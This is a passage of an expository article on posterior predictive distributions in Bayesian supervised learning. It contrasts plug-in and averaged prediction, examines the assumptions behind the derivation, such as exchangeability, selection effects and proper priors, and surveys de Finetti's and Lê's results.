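# Posterior predictive distributions in Bayesian supervised learning, and the conditions under which they apply

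## Two ways to predict from a fitted model

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior predictive distribution is the probability distribution of a new observation given the observations already made. In supervised learning, which predicts labels from inputs, the new observation is a label. For example, a hospital may have past patients' test results (the inputs) and diagnoses (the labels), and its doctors may want to know how probable a particular diagnosis is for a new patient. A probabilistic prediction gives a probability for every possible label instead of a single best guess.

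The training data $D$ consist of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their observed labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A test point is a new input $x^*$ whose label $y^*$ was not used in the fitting. Predicting $y^*$ from $x^*$ and $D$ requires a model, which has two parts. The first is a family of distributions $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ for the label given the input, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$ (a single number in the simplest cases, millions of them in a neural network). The second is a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the parameter before the training data are observed.

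If someone told the forecaster the right $\theta$, prediction would be a matter of reading off $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$. Usually nobody can. The common way round this is to compute one estimate $\hat\theta$ from the training data and put it where the unknown value should go:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \hat\theta).$$

This is the plug-in prediction. The estimate is often the maximum-likelihood value, the $\theta$ under which the observed labels were most probable.

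A Bayesian forecaster keeps all the values of $\theta$ in play. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ after the training data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The value at which this density is highest is the MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori"), and plugging it in is still plug-in prediction, even though a prior went into it. The posterior predictive distribution instead averages the predictions of every parameter value, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

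$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

The University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian inference and prediction* teaches students to work out what they would predict for each possible value of the missing quantity, and then to weight each prediction by the probability of that value. Both formulas assume, among other things, that the labels are independent of one another given $\theta$.

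### Three heads in three flips

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three flips, and we want to predict the probability of tails on the fourth. This is supervised learning without inputs, since every flip happens under the same conditions, so the formulas omit $x$. The label is heads or tails, and $\theta$ is the coin's probability of heads.

For a given $\theta$, three heads in a row have probability $\theta^3$. This probability increases up to $\theta = 1$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1 and the plug-in prediction gives tails probability 0. One flip is enough to produce this result. In *Discrete Binary Distributions*, Tewari (2025) considers a coin that has come up heads once, and maximum likelihood leads to the conclusion that "This coin only generates heads".

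Now take a uniform prior, which treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 alike. The posterior is proportional to $\theta^3$, and since $\theta^3$ integrates to $1/4$ over that range, the density must be $4\theta^3$. Statisticians call this the Beta(4,1) distribution. It has its peak at $\theta = 1$, exactly where the likelihood had it, so the MAP estimate is also 1 and a forecaster who switches from maximum likelihood to MAP gains nothing here. But the peak is a poor summary of the whole. The posterior probability that $\theta$ lies below 0.9 is $0.9^4$, about 66%, and there is still a 1-in-16 chance that the coin favours tails. Averaging over all of it gives

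$$p(\text{tails} \mid D) = \int_0^1 (1-\theta)\, 4\theta^3 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{5}.$$

We can compare the two predictions, 0 and 1/5, by their log scores. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the label that occurred, so lower is better. If the fourth flip lands heads, the plug-in prediction scores a perfect 0 and the posterior predictive scores $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ (with natural logarithms). If it lands tails, the posterior predictive scores about 1.61 and the plug-in prediction scores infinity, so the plug-in's total score stays infinite however well it predicts later flips.

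One flip is partly luck. To compare the methods for a coin of a given bias, one takes the expected log score and subtracts the score that a forecaster would expect who knew the true distribution. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the expected extra log score from predicting with a distribution $q$ when labels come from $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

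Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The posterior predictive then has an expected loss about 0.04 higher per flip than the true probability would. The plug-in has infinite expected loss for this coin and any other that can land tails. For a two-headed coin, however, the plug-in is exactly right, and the posterior predictive has a loss of 0.22 per flip. The posterior predictive therefore doesn't predict better for every coin, and any claim that it is the best prediction has to be about performance averaged over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by the prior.

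The textbook section *7.4 Overfitting* proposes a simulation that can show how often a zero like this does harm. One fixes a probability, draws a handful of training examples from it, scores the resulting estimate on, say, 100 fresh cases, and repeats this a thousand times. The raw frequency does very badly under the log score, partly because a label missing from the training data can turn up in the test set. The section's remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of each label before dividing. For three heads and no tails, this gives tails a probability of $(0+1)/(3+2) = 1/5$. This matches the integral above because, for a coin with a uniform prior, averaging over the posterior is always equivalent to adding one to each count.

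The value 4/5 for heads is the posterior mean of $\theta$, so plugging in the mean instead of the peak would have given the same prediction for the fourth flip. With a single yes-or-no label, a suitable estimate can always reproduce the averaged prediction, so the error above came from the choice of estimate. The averaged prediction can differ from every plug-in prediction only when several flips are predicted together or the label is of a richer kind.

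The gap between the two predictions shrinks as flips accumulate. Course notes from the University of Toronto use the example of a coin with 55 heads in 100 flips, and explain that different ways of fitting a model tend to agree when data are plentiful but can disagree sharply when data are scarce. For that coin, maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 0.550, and the uniform-prior average gives $56/102$, or 0.549.

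### Noise in the label and uncertainty about the parameter

A forecaster can be unsure of a coin's next flip for two reasons. The first is noise in the label, because even someone who knew that the coin had $\theta = 0.8$ could not say how it would land. The second is that the forecaster does not know $\theta$. More training data reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Machine-learning researchers often call the first kind aleatoric and the second epistemic.

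The variance of the prediction splits along the same line. Code heads as 1 and tails as 0. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^* \mid D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\theta(1-\theta) \mid D]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{uncertainty about } \theta}.$$

After three heads, the total variance is 0.160, of which 0.133 is noise and 0.027, or a sixth, comes from uncertainty about $\theta$. Under a uniform prior, that share is $1/(n+3)$ after $n$ flips, which is just under 1% for the coin with 100 flips.

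Plug-in prediction omits the second term because it treats $\theta$ as known to equal the estimate. Kuboki warns that this can seriously understate the spread of $y$. In the three-heads case, the first term is also zero, because the forecaster computes the noise from the estimate too, and a coin with $\hat\theta = 1$ has no noise.

The coin hides one thing that matters a good deal in supervised learning, which is that uncertainty about the parameter can weigh more at some inputs than at others. Linear regression shows it. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights play the part of $\theta$. With a Gaussian prior the posterior over the weights is Gaussian too, with some mean $m$ and covariance matrix $V$, and the integral has an exact solution, which the University of Edinburgh notes derive. The posterior predictive at $x^*$ is Gaussian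 with

$$\text{mean } m^\top x^*, \qquad \text{variance } x^{*\top} V x^* + \sigma^2 .$$

The noise term in the predictive variance is the same for every test input, but the term for uncertainty in the weights grows as the input moves further in directions where the data constrain the weights poorly. For example, if a model has a single weight with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the predictive variance at $x^* = 2$ is 1.04, which is close enough to the plug-in variance of 1. At $x^* = 20$ the predictive variance is 5, while the plug-in variance is still 1.

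In this model, both methods centre the prediction on the same value, because the posterior mean of the weights is also the MAP estimate. It also equals the estimate from regularised least squares, a standard non-Bayesian method that penalises large weights. A forecaster judged only on squared error should therefore report the same number either way, as the notes state. The width of the prediction matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. The notes give the example of a baker deciding how many loaves to make. A baker who hates throwing bread away should bake fewer than the expected sales, and how many fewer depends on the whole distribution.

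### From Laplace to neural networks

Pierre-Simon Laplace used this averaging in his 1774 memoir on the probability of causes. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes the memoir as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the practice of reasoning from observed events back to their causes. Laplace supposed a number of possible causes, all initially equally probable. *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)* (Gill, 2021) puts the argument into modern notation, where the probability of a second event after a first is the sum, over all causes, of the second event's probability under each cause times that cause's probability given the first event. Replacing the causes with values of $\theta$ and the sum with an integral gives the posterior predictive distribution.

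With a uniform prior, averaging over the posterior after $n$ successes and no failures gives Laplace's rule of succession, which says that the next trial succeeds with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After three heads, the probability of another is 4/5. The rule had early critics, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, count Laplace himself among those who saw that it does not fit cases where background knowledge suggests that a general law may hold. A uniform prior gives the hypothesis "this coin always lands heads" probability zero, and no number of heads can raise it. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different prior, which in its simplest form puts half the probability on $\theta = 1$ and spreads the other half evenly. The probability of a failure after $n$ successes then drops from $1/(n+2)$ to $1/(n+2)^2$. After three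 heads, the probability of tails is 1/25 instead of 1/5, and the difference comes entirely from the prior.

In the twentieth century, the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti argued that the purpose of the theory is to make predictions of this kind. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) explains that, in his view, probability applies to observable events, and a distribution over parameters is only an intermediate step from past observations to future ones.

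The American statistician Seymour Geisser came to a similar position from applied work. According to Christensen and Johnson (2008), his interest in prediction began with Bayesian classification, and he gave an early statement of the programme in a 1971 article. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he complained that statisticians kept turning their clients' questions about data into questions about parameters, many of which were artificial constructs that did not exist outside the model. He also thought this habit was safe for statisticians, because no observation can expose a bad estimate of something unobservable, whereas a client can hold back part of the data and use it to test a prediction. He called the predictive distribution "the ultimate in statistical prediction" and regarded every other forecast as a summary of it. In the same year, Aitchison and Dunsmore (1975), in the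 preface to *Statistical Prediction Analysis*, counted as prediction any problem of inference whose solution depends on envisaging some future occurrence, which covers far more than everyday forecasting.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the early 1990s. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a neural-network classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior distribution of its parameters. The integral has no exact solution for these networks, so he used a simple approximation that "moderates" the outputs of the single most probable network, and reported that this improved performance. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal instead averaged the outputs of many networks, with weights sampled from the posterior by simulation. He argued that searching for one optimal set of weights can lead to overfitting.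 In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1994), he identified two distinctive features of Bayesian learning: choosing a prior from background knowledge and integrating over the posterior. He acknowledged that both are difficult for neural networks, because a prior over network weights has no obvious connection to what people know about the problem, and the integration requires a great deal of computation.

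Shalizi (2026), in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, questions whether the extra width is worth having. He grants that the Bayesian route to a predictive distribution is much more straightforward, but does not believe that a prior really represents anyone's initial uncertainty. If the model contains the true distribution, a plug-in prediction with a consistent estimator (one that converges on the true parameter as data accumulate) converges on the right prediction, and the Bayesian average at best does the same. He writes that it is "not at all obvious" whether the added spread gets anything right before then. The three-heads coin example partly supports him. The plug-in prediction of 0 was plainly bad, but the Bayesian replacement could be 1/5 or 1/25, depending on a prior that three flips can hardly test. The remaining question is what must be true of the data, the model, the prior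 and the computation for the Bayesian average to be the right prediction.

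## How the posterior predictive is derived, and what each step assumes

Suppose a forecaster has one joint probability distribution over the parameter, the training data and the test point. The rules of probability then fix the prediction. The forecaster takes the joint distribution of the test label and the parameter given everything observed, integrates the parameter out, and splits the integrand with the product rule:

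$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^*, \theta \mid x^*, D)\, d\theta = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta, D)\, p(\theta \mid x^*, D)\, d\theta.$$

This equation holds for every joint distribution, so it makes no claim about the world that could turn out false. Fortini and Petrone write the Bayesian predictive distribution in this general way, with the past observations still present in the first factor. The formula that supervised learning normally uses is shorter:

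$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

The first factor no longer depends on the training data $D$, nor the second on the test input $x^*$. Forecasters usually simplify $p(\theta \mid D)$ further, computing it by multiplying the prior by one term $p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$ for each training example. Each of these steps assumes something about how the data arose that is false in some ordinary cases.

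### Labels that depend on earlier labels

Dropping $D$ from the first factor requires that someone who knew $\theta$ and $x^*$ would learn nothing more about the test label from the old labels. Statisticians call this conditional independence given $\theta$. It is much weaker than plain independence. As Fortini and Petrone point out, a forecaster who treated the observations as independent would give the next one the same probability whatever came before. When a coin lands heads three times, a fourth head becomes more probable only because the forecaster doesn't know $\theta$ and the flips are evidence about it.

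Measurements taken over time often violate conditional independence. Suppose the label is a river's daily level, equal to a long-run mean $\theta$ plus an error with standard deviation 1, and on average 80% of one day's error carries over to the next. If the river is 2 units above $\theta$ today, someone who knew $\theta$ would expect it to be 1.6 units above $\theta$ tomorrow, with a variance of 0.36. The shorter formula omits today's level and centres the prediction on $\theta$, with a variance of 1.

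Ignoring the carry-over makes the forecast for tomorrow too wide, but it also makes the posterior for the long-run mean too narrow, because multiplying one likelihood term per day treats each day as independent evidence. With this much carry-over, 90 days of measurements determine the mean only about as well as 10 independent ones would, so the computed posterior is about three times narrower than it should be.

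The fix is to return to the general equation and keep the relevant part of the past in the first factor. For the river, that means predicting from $\theta$ and today's level together. The prediction still averages over a posterior, but the model now describes a process in time instead of separate cases.

### Inputs that carry information about the parameter

Dropping $x^*$ from $p(\theta \mid x^*, D)$ requires that a new input, seen without its label, should leave the forecaster's beliefs about $\theta$ unchanged. The usual argument gives the inputs a parameter of their own, $\phi$. If the inputs follow $p(x \mid \phi)$, the labels follow $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, and the prior is a product $p(\theta)\,p(\phi)$, then

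$$p(\theta, \phi \mid x^*, D) \propto \Big[p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\Big] \Big[p(\phi)\, p(x^* \mid \phi) \prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i \mid \phi)\Big].$$

The left bracket contains only $\theta$ and the right bracket only $\phi$, so integrating over $\phi$ removes the right bracket and leaves the usual posterior. The forecaster never has to specify how the inputs are distributed, which is very convenient when the inputs are images or medical records.

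Machine-learning researchers call a model of the labels given the inputs discriminative. A generative model runs the other way. Its parameter describes how inputs arise from labels, $p(x \mid y, \theta)$, and Bayes' rule turns this into a prediction with the help of the share $\pi(y)$ of each label in the population. Argouarc’h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024), in *Generative vs. discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification*, compare the two and find that in a generative model the test input does two jobs. It is evidence about its own label, and it is also evidence about $\theta$. The correct posterior predictive is then

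$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \propto \pi(y^*) \int p(x^* \mid y^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

and averaging the model's predictions over $p(\theta \mid D)$, as the familiar formula does, gives the exact answer only for discriminative models.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a new blood test comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. After the training data, there is a probability of 1/2 that the test works, meaning it is positive for 90% of sick patients, and a probability of 1/2 that it is worthless, meaning it is positive for 10% of them too. A new patient tests positive. The patient is sick with probability 0.9 if the test works and 0.5 if it is worthless. The familiar formula weights these equally and gives 0.70. But a positive result is five times as probable if the test works (50% of all patients would test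 positive, against 10%), so it raises the probability that the test works from 1/2 to 5/6. The correct answer is $\tfrac56 \times 0.9 + \tfrac16 \times 0.5 \approx 0.83$.

The same clinic could also learn about the test from patients whose disease status it never finds out. If 48 of 100 undiagnosed patients test positive, the worthless-test hypothesis is nearly ruled out, since it predicted about 10. Learning from labelled and unlabelled cases together is called semi-supervised learning, and it works here because the inputs carry information about $\theta$. In a discriminative model with separate priors for $\theta$ and $\phi$, no number of unlabelled inputs would change any prediction. A forecaster who wants to learn from unlabelled cases therefore has to model the inputs, so Argouarc’h and colleagues develop their Bayesian semi-supervised method for the generative case.

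### How cases come to have labels

The product of likelihood terms also assumes that the labelled cases are fair examples of the relation between input and label. Let $s = 1$ mean that a case ended up in the training data. Among such cases, the label has the distribution

$$p(y \mid x, s = 1, \theta) = \frac{p(s = 1 \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\sum_{y'} p(s = 1 \mid x, y')\, p(y' \mid x, \theta)}.$$

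If an example's chance of inclusion in the training data depends only on its input, that chance cancels and the usual likelihood is right. A hospital can therefore oversample elderly patients without making this likelihood wrong, provided that age is among the inputs. The usual likelihood is wrong when the chance of inclusion depends on the label, because the chance then doesn't cancel.

Case-control studies deliberately select on the label. For a disease that affects 1% of people, a random sample would contain very few sick people, so the researchers recruit, say, 100 people with the disease and 100 without. A sick person is then 99 times as likely as a healthy person to enter the study, and at every input the odds of disease in the data are 99 times the odds in the population. For patients with a true risk of 2%, the odds rise from 1 to 49 in the population to 99 to 49 in the study, which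 is a probability of 67%. Applying the usual posterior predictive formula to these data will give a prediction near 67%, and collecting more data in the same way will make the posterior more concentrated without correcting the error.

Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The distortion affects only the constant, which comes out too high by $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. Someone who knows how common the disease is can subtract 4.6 from the constant and predict correctly.

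A generative model is the safer choice under case-control sampling, even though the familiar integral fails for it, if the modeller knows the population share $\pi(y)$ and can describe the inputs well enough. Selecting on the label leaves the distribution of inputs within each label unchanged, and $\pi(y)$ enters separately. Argouarc’h and colleagues use this difference between generative and discriminative models to explain why discriminative models can perform poorly when one label dominates the training data. A discriminative model has an implicit prior over the test label, which depends on the mix of labels in the training data and which the modeller cannot set. Their simulations, on straight-line regression and on classification with neural networks, agree with the analysis.

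The way inputs are selected invalidates the derivation only if unseen labels influence the selection. A researcher may use the labels collected so far to decide which input to have labelled next. Given the data already in $D$, the probability of that decision is the same for every $\theta$, so it drops out of the posterior. The same condition applies to test points. If doctors ask for a prediction only when something they have noticed, but not recorded in $x^*$, makes them suspect the disease, then the patients with input $x^*$ for whom they ask are more likely to have the disease than $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$ implies. A difference between the training and test input distributions (covariate shift) does not by itself invalidate the derivation, though it can make the prediction depend heavily on the prior.

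### One joint distribution

The general equation started from one joint distribution over training and test labels, but a forecaster can make predictions that fit no such distribution without noticing. If a coin has landed heads three times, and the prior on its heads probability $\theta$ is uniform, the next flip lands heads with probability 4/5. A forecaster who has to predict the next two flips together might square this and give two heads a probability of 16/25. But if the fourth flip landed heads, the same forecaster would raise the probability for the fifth to 5/6, which makes the probability of two heads $\tfrac45 \times \tfrac56 = \tfrac23$. No single joint distribution can assign both probabilities to the same event. Averaging over the posterior gives the right one directly, because $\int_0^1 \theta^2 \cdot 4\theta^3\, d\theta = \tfrac23$.

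Predictions should also remain consistent when test points are added or removed. Suppose a hospital's program rescales each blood value by the average among the patients submitted that day. A patient's predicted risk then depends on who else came in, and generally no joint distribution would yield all of these predictions. In the generative model of the blood test, other patients' results also affect the prediction, but they do so as evidence. The model gives those results a distribution, and the prediction for one patient alone equals the average of the predictions the forecaster would make after seeing the others' results.

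### A proper posterior and an honest prior

The integral is a probability distribution only if the posterior is proper, meaning that its total mass is finite and can be scaled to 1. A proper prior ensures this unless the data are impossible under the model. Statisticians also use improper priors, which have infinite mass, and the posterior then has to be checked. One such prior for the coin is proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. After three heads, the posterior is proportional to $\theta^2/(1-\theta)$, whose integral is infinite because of the values near $\theta = 1$, so there is no posterior predictive. Adding one tail makes the posterior proper, and it then predicts heads with probability 3/4, the raw frequency. In linear regression, a flat prior on the weights fails in the same way if there are more weights than training examples, because the data do not constrain some combinations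 of weights. A sampling program applied to an improper posterior may still return ordinary-looking but meaningless numbers.

The prior must also not depend on the test labels. After three heads, the uniform prior gives tails a probability of 1/5, and a prior that puts half its mass on a two-headed coin and spreads the rest evenly gives 1/25. A forecaster who sees the fourth flip and then picks the prior that predicted it better assigns 24/25 to heads if it lands heads and 1/5 to tails if it lands tails. These add up to 1.16, so they don't form a probability distribution. Analysts make the same mistake when they try many priors and report the one with the best test score. Choosing a prior by its fit to the training data is less serious because the test labels remain unseen, but it uses the training data twice and so tends to understate the uncertainty.

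### Why there should be a parameter at all

The derivation so far assumes a parameter $\theta$, but as Geisser complained, many parameters do not exist outside the model. De Finetti showed in 1931 that a forecaster can start with the observations alone and obtain the parameter as a consequence.

He starts from exchangeability, the judgement that a sequence of observations is equally probable in every order. Independent flips of a coin with a known bias are exchangeable, but so are many dependent sequences. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) illustrates this with draws from one of two equally likely urns. Suppose 90% of the balls in one urn are white and 10% in the other, and someone draws repeatedly from the chosen urn, putting the ball back each time. The first ball is white with probability 0.5. If it is white, the chosen urn is probably the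 one with mostly white balls, and the probability of white on the second draw rises to 0.82. The draws are therefore dependent, but their order doesn't affect the probability of a sequence.

De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has this structure, with a possibly continuous range of urns. For some distribution $\mu$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and for every $n$,

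$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \theta^{y_i}(1-\theta)^{1-y_i}\, d\mu(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a model with conditionally independent labels and a prior $\mu$. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to other kinds of labels, where the mixture is over whole distributions instead of a single number. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) states that assuming independent draws from an unknown distribution, with a prior over that distribution, is logically equivalent to assuming exchangeability.

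In the version of the theorem that Fortini and Petrone give, the parameter is the limit to which the observed frequencies converge with probability one, and the prior is the forecaster's distribution over that limit. They warn against reading the theorem as a description of how the data came about. An urn's unknown composition, for example, is fixed rather than drawn at random from a prior, and the distribution over it expresses what the forecaster knows.

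The theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. The two draws are exchangeable but can't both be white, whereas any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws with an overall probability of 1/2 for white gives two whites a probability of at least 1/4. The theorem also gives a prior over all possible distributions, while most models use a small family, such as the Gaussians. Restricting the prior to such a family requires a further judgement. For example, a forecaster might judge that the mean and variance of past observations contain everything relevant to predicting the next one, which under some conditions leads to a parametric family. If that judgement is wrong, the model is misspecified even when the observations are exchangeable.

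### Input-label pairs drawn at random

Supervised learning fits this scheme most easily when each example is a pair, say a patient's record and diagnosis, and the forecaster considers the pairs exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem then yields an unknown joint distribution of inputs and labels, which factors into a distribution of inputs and a distribution of labels given inputs. The labels are then conditionally independent, and the test point belongs to the same sequence as the training data.

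It does not show that the input distribution may be ignored, because the prior can still tie the two parts together, as it did for the blood test. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) gives the extra condition that rules this out. Suppose the pairs are infinitely exchangeable and the past labels do not help predict the next input once the past inputs are known. Then the inputs and the labels given the inputs have separate parameters, which are independent under the prior. The result covers binary and categorical data, and the paper conjectures that it also holds for continuous data.

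This result is useful because it replaces an assumption about unobservable parameters with one about observable quantities, which people can argue about. The condition fails at the clinic. If most of the known sick patients have tested positive, the test probably works, so the next patient is more likely to test positive than the past test results alone would suggest. Guo and colleagues connect the condition to the direction of causation. In their medical example, a patient's symptom causes a doctor's diagnosis, and other patients' symptoms don't help explain how the doctor gets from one to the other. If the label is the diagnosis the doctor writes down, the input causes the label, and there is a case for leaving the inputs out of the model. If the label is the disease itself, the label causes the input, and test results without labels can be informative. This argument assumes that the mechanism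 producing a cause and the mechanism turning it into an effect carry no information about each other, which is often reasonable but not guaranteed by probability theory.

### Inputs fixed by design

Inputs are often not drawn at random. In a drug trial, for example, an experimenter chooses the doses, and there is no reason to think that labels at different doses are interchangeable, because the forecaster knows that the patients' doses differ. De Finetti considered such cases in 1938. Fortini and Petrone recount his example of two coins that look nearly alike. The forecaster would not treat flips of different coins as interchangeable, but would still let one coin's flips influence predictions about the other, less directly than the other coin's own flips do.

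Observations are partially exchangeable if the forecaster may reorder them within each type but not across types. In supervised learning the types are the input values. If there could be infinitely many observations of every type, a version of de Finetti's theorem holds. Each type $j$ has an unknown label distribution $F_j$, and given all the $F_j$, the labels are independent and each label of type $j$ has distribution $F_j$. The prior is now a joint one over $(F_1, \dots, F_M)$, and it determines how labels of one type affect predictions for another. In an example from Fortini and Petrone, several hospitals record whether patients' tumours shrink. If all give the same treatment, the forecaster may treat the hospitals themselves as exchangeable. If they give different doses, the prior should instead make the success rates similar where the doses are close. Under the forecaster's own probabilities,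 the expected squared error in estimating one hospital's rate is no larger with the other hospitals' data than without them.

Inputs in supervised learning rarely repeat. Two patients, for example, almost never have identical records. If every type has a single observation, there is nothing to reorder within a type, so partial exchangeability imposes no symmetry constraint. Fortini and Petrone note that for a basic regression with fixed inputs and no repeats, partial exchangeability reduces to conditional independence of the labels given the regression parameter. Only the form of the regression function then relates one input to another. In this common setting, the modeller has to introduce $\theta$ as an assumption, because it does not follow from de Finetti's reasoning.

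Partial exchangeability does not require similar inputs to have similar label distributions. Campbell, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Local Exchangeability*, propose a condition that does. The modeller specifies a distance $d$ between 0 and 1 for every pair of inputs. Labels are locally exchangeable if moving them from some inputs to others changes the probability of any event by at most the sum of the distances moved. If two patients are 0.02 apart, swapping their labels can change any probability by at most 0.04, because each of the two labels moves 0.02. Dated documents are a natural case, since few people would object to exchanging documents written one day apart, though exchanging documents from different decades is harder to justify.

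This turns out to be enough for a theorem of de Finetti's kind. Provided there are infinitely many possible inputs arbitrarily near each input of interest, labels are locally exchangeable if and only if they are independent given a random collection of label distributions $G_x$, one for each input, with

$$\mathrm{E}\,|G_x(A) - G_{x'}(A)| \le d(x, x') \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

The theorem does not require any input to be observed twice. Judging near neighbours to be nearly interchangeable implies both the conditional independence and a prior under which the label distribution changes gradually, on average, from one input to the next. Individual label distributions may still jump, provided the location of the jump is uncertain. If $d$ shrinks to zero with the ordinary distance between inputs, a jump at a known location is ruled out. For instance, if a pension scheme starts at 65,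 retirement among people just under and just over that age is not nearly exchangeable, so the modeller has to build the break into $d$. The modeller has to choose $d$ before the theorem has any content, and the theorem still leaves open which prior to use.

### Lê's general definition

Hông Vân Lê's *Probabilistic Morphisms and Bayesian Supervised Learning* (2025) takes conditional independence as the definition of Bayesian supervised learning. The task is to find the joint distribution of the test labels, given labelled training inputs and a list of test inputs. The usual non-Bayesian treatment assumes that all input-label pairs come independently from one unknown distribution. Lê's model gives the inputs no distribution and treats them only as the points at which labels are requested.

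A Bayesian supervised learning model, in her definition, consists of a set of parameter values, a prior probability distribution over them, and a rule that assigns each parameter value a map from inputs to label distributions. Given the parameter, the labels of any list of inputs are independent, and each follows the distribution that the map assigns to its input. The 2025 paper calls such labels conditionally i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). *Batch Learning Equals Online Learning in Bayesian Supervised Learning* (Lê, 2026) more accurately describes them as conditionally independent and possibly not identically distributed, since different inputs can have different label distributions.

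Lê proves that one can always replace the parameter in this framework with the map itself, so every model of this kind amounts to a prior over maps from inputs to label distributions. If there is only one possible input, the map is a single distribution, and the model becomes the classical one for repeated observations such as coin flips. Another special case is Gaussian process regression, which uses a prior over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

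Several of the conditions above are built into the definition. The prior must be a probability distribution, which excludes improper priors. The inputs are not random, so they cannot carry information about the parameter. As Lê notes, the predictions are also consistent with one another, in that marginalizing out the extra labels from the joint distribution for a longer list of test points gives the distribution for the shorter list. The framework excludes models in which unlabelled inputs are evidence, and models of river levels that depend on yesterday's level even when $\theta$ is known. It also assumes that the training labels were not selected according to their values.

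Lê's first main result on prediction is that the posterior predictive is a true conditional distribution. This needs proof because, when labels are real numbers, any exact set of training labels has probability zero, so dividing probabilities to condition on it gives $0/0$. Densities usually solve this, but some models have no common density. One example is the Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions that need not belong to any parametric family. Lê therefore defines the posterior as a rule that assigns each set of training labels a distribution over the parameter and, combined with the distribution of the labels, reproduces the joint distribution of labels and parameter. She then proves that averaging the model's predictions over this posterior gives the conditional distribution of the test labels given the training labels, under the model's joint distribution.

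That conditional distribution is unique almost surely, meaning that two versions of it can disagree only on a set of training labels to which the model gave probability zero in advance. This guarantee is relative to the forecaster's model, which may give probability zero to labels that actually occur. For example, if a forecaster is certain that a coin has two heads and it lands tails, any prediction for the next flip is consistent with the theory.

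Lê's second result is that updating on one example at a time gives the same posterior as updating on all of them at once. In the coin example, the uniform prior has density 1, and three successive heads turn it into $2\theta$, then $3\theta^2$, then $4\theta^3$. Processing the three flips together also gives $4\theta^3$. For models with densities, this follows from multiplying the likelihood terms in sequence. By her account, the most general earlier theorems required either discrete data or densities, while hers requires only that the labels be conditionally independent. For Gaussian process regression, the resulting recursion for predictions reduces to the Kalman filter, a method from around 1960 for tracking a changing system as measurements arrive. The result applies to exact posteriors. A program that approximates the posterior after each example can accumulate errors, and its output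 may then depend on the order of the data.

A posterior exists for each finite set of inputs and for all the usual kinds of label. When the set of possible inputs is uncountable, as it is for any continuous measurement, Lê does not claim that these posteriors always combine into one posterior over the whole map. This gap does not prevent prediction, because any actual problem has finitely many training and test inputs.

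Lê does not settle how to define predictive consistency, the property that the posterior predictive converges to the true label distribution as training data accumulate. For a single coin, it is clear what more data means. But when inputs are not drawn at random, more examples may not improve predictions at other inputs, since a million patients aged 40 may reveal nothing about patients aged 80. The 2025 paper lists consistency as an open problem, and the 2026 paper offers only a possible approach, which is to fix a finite set of inputs, require each to appear infinitely often in the training data, and ask for convergence at test points in that set. Lê observes that this agrees with the classical notion when there is only one input, and with the condition in an existing consistency theorem for Gaussian processes. It does not cover a test input that never appears in the training data, where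 the prediction depends on how the prior relates that input to the others.

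## Why averaging over the posterior gives the best prediction under the model

If a forecaster holds one joint distribution and conditions on the training data, the posterior predictive is their probability for the test label, and reporting any other number would misstate it. Someone who prefers to plug in an estimate may not accept a joint distribution or see any reason to condition. Statisticians and philosophers have tried to give a reason, using arguments about bets, expected scores, and limits on the total loss over a run of predictions. These arguments rest on different assumptions and don't all prove the same thing.

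### Bets that lose money whatever happens

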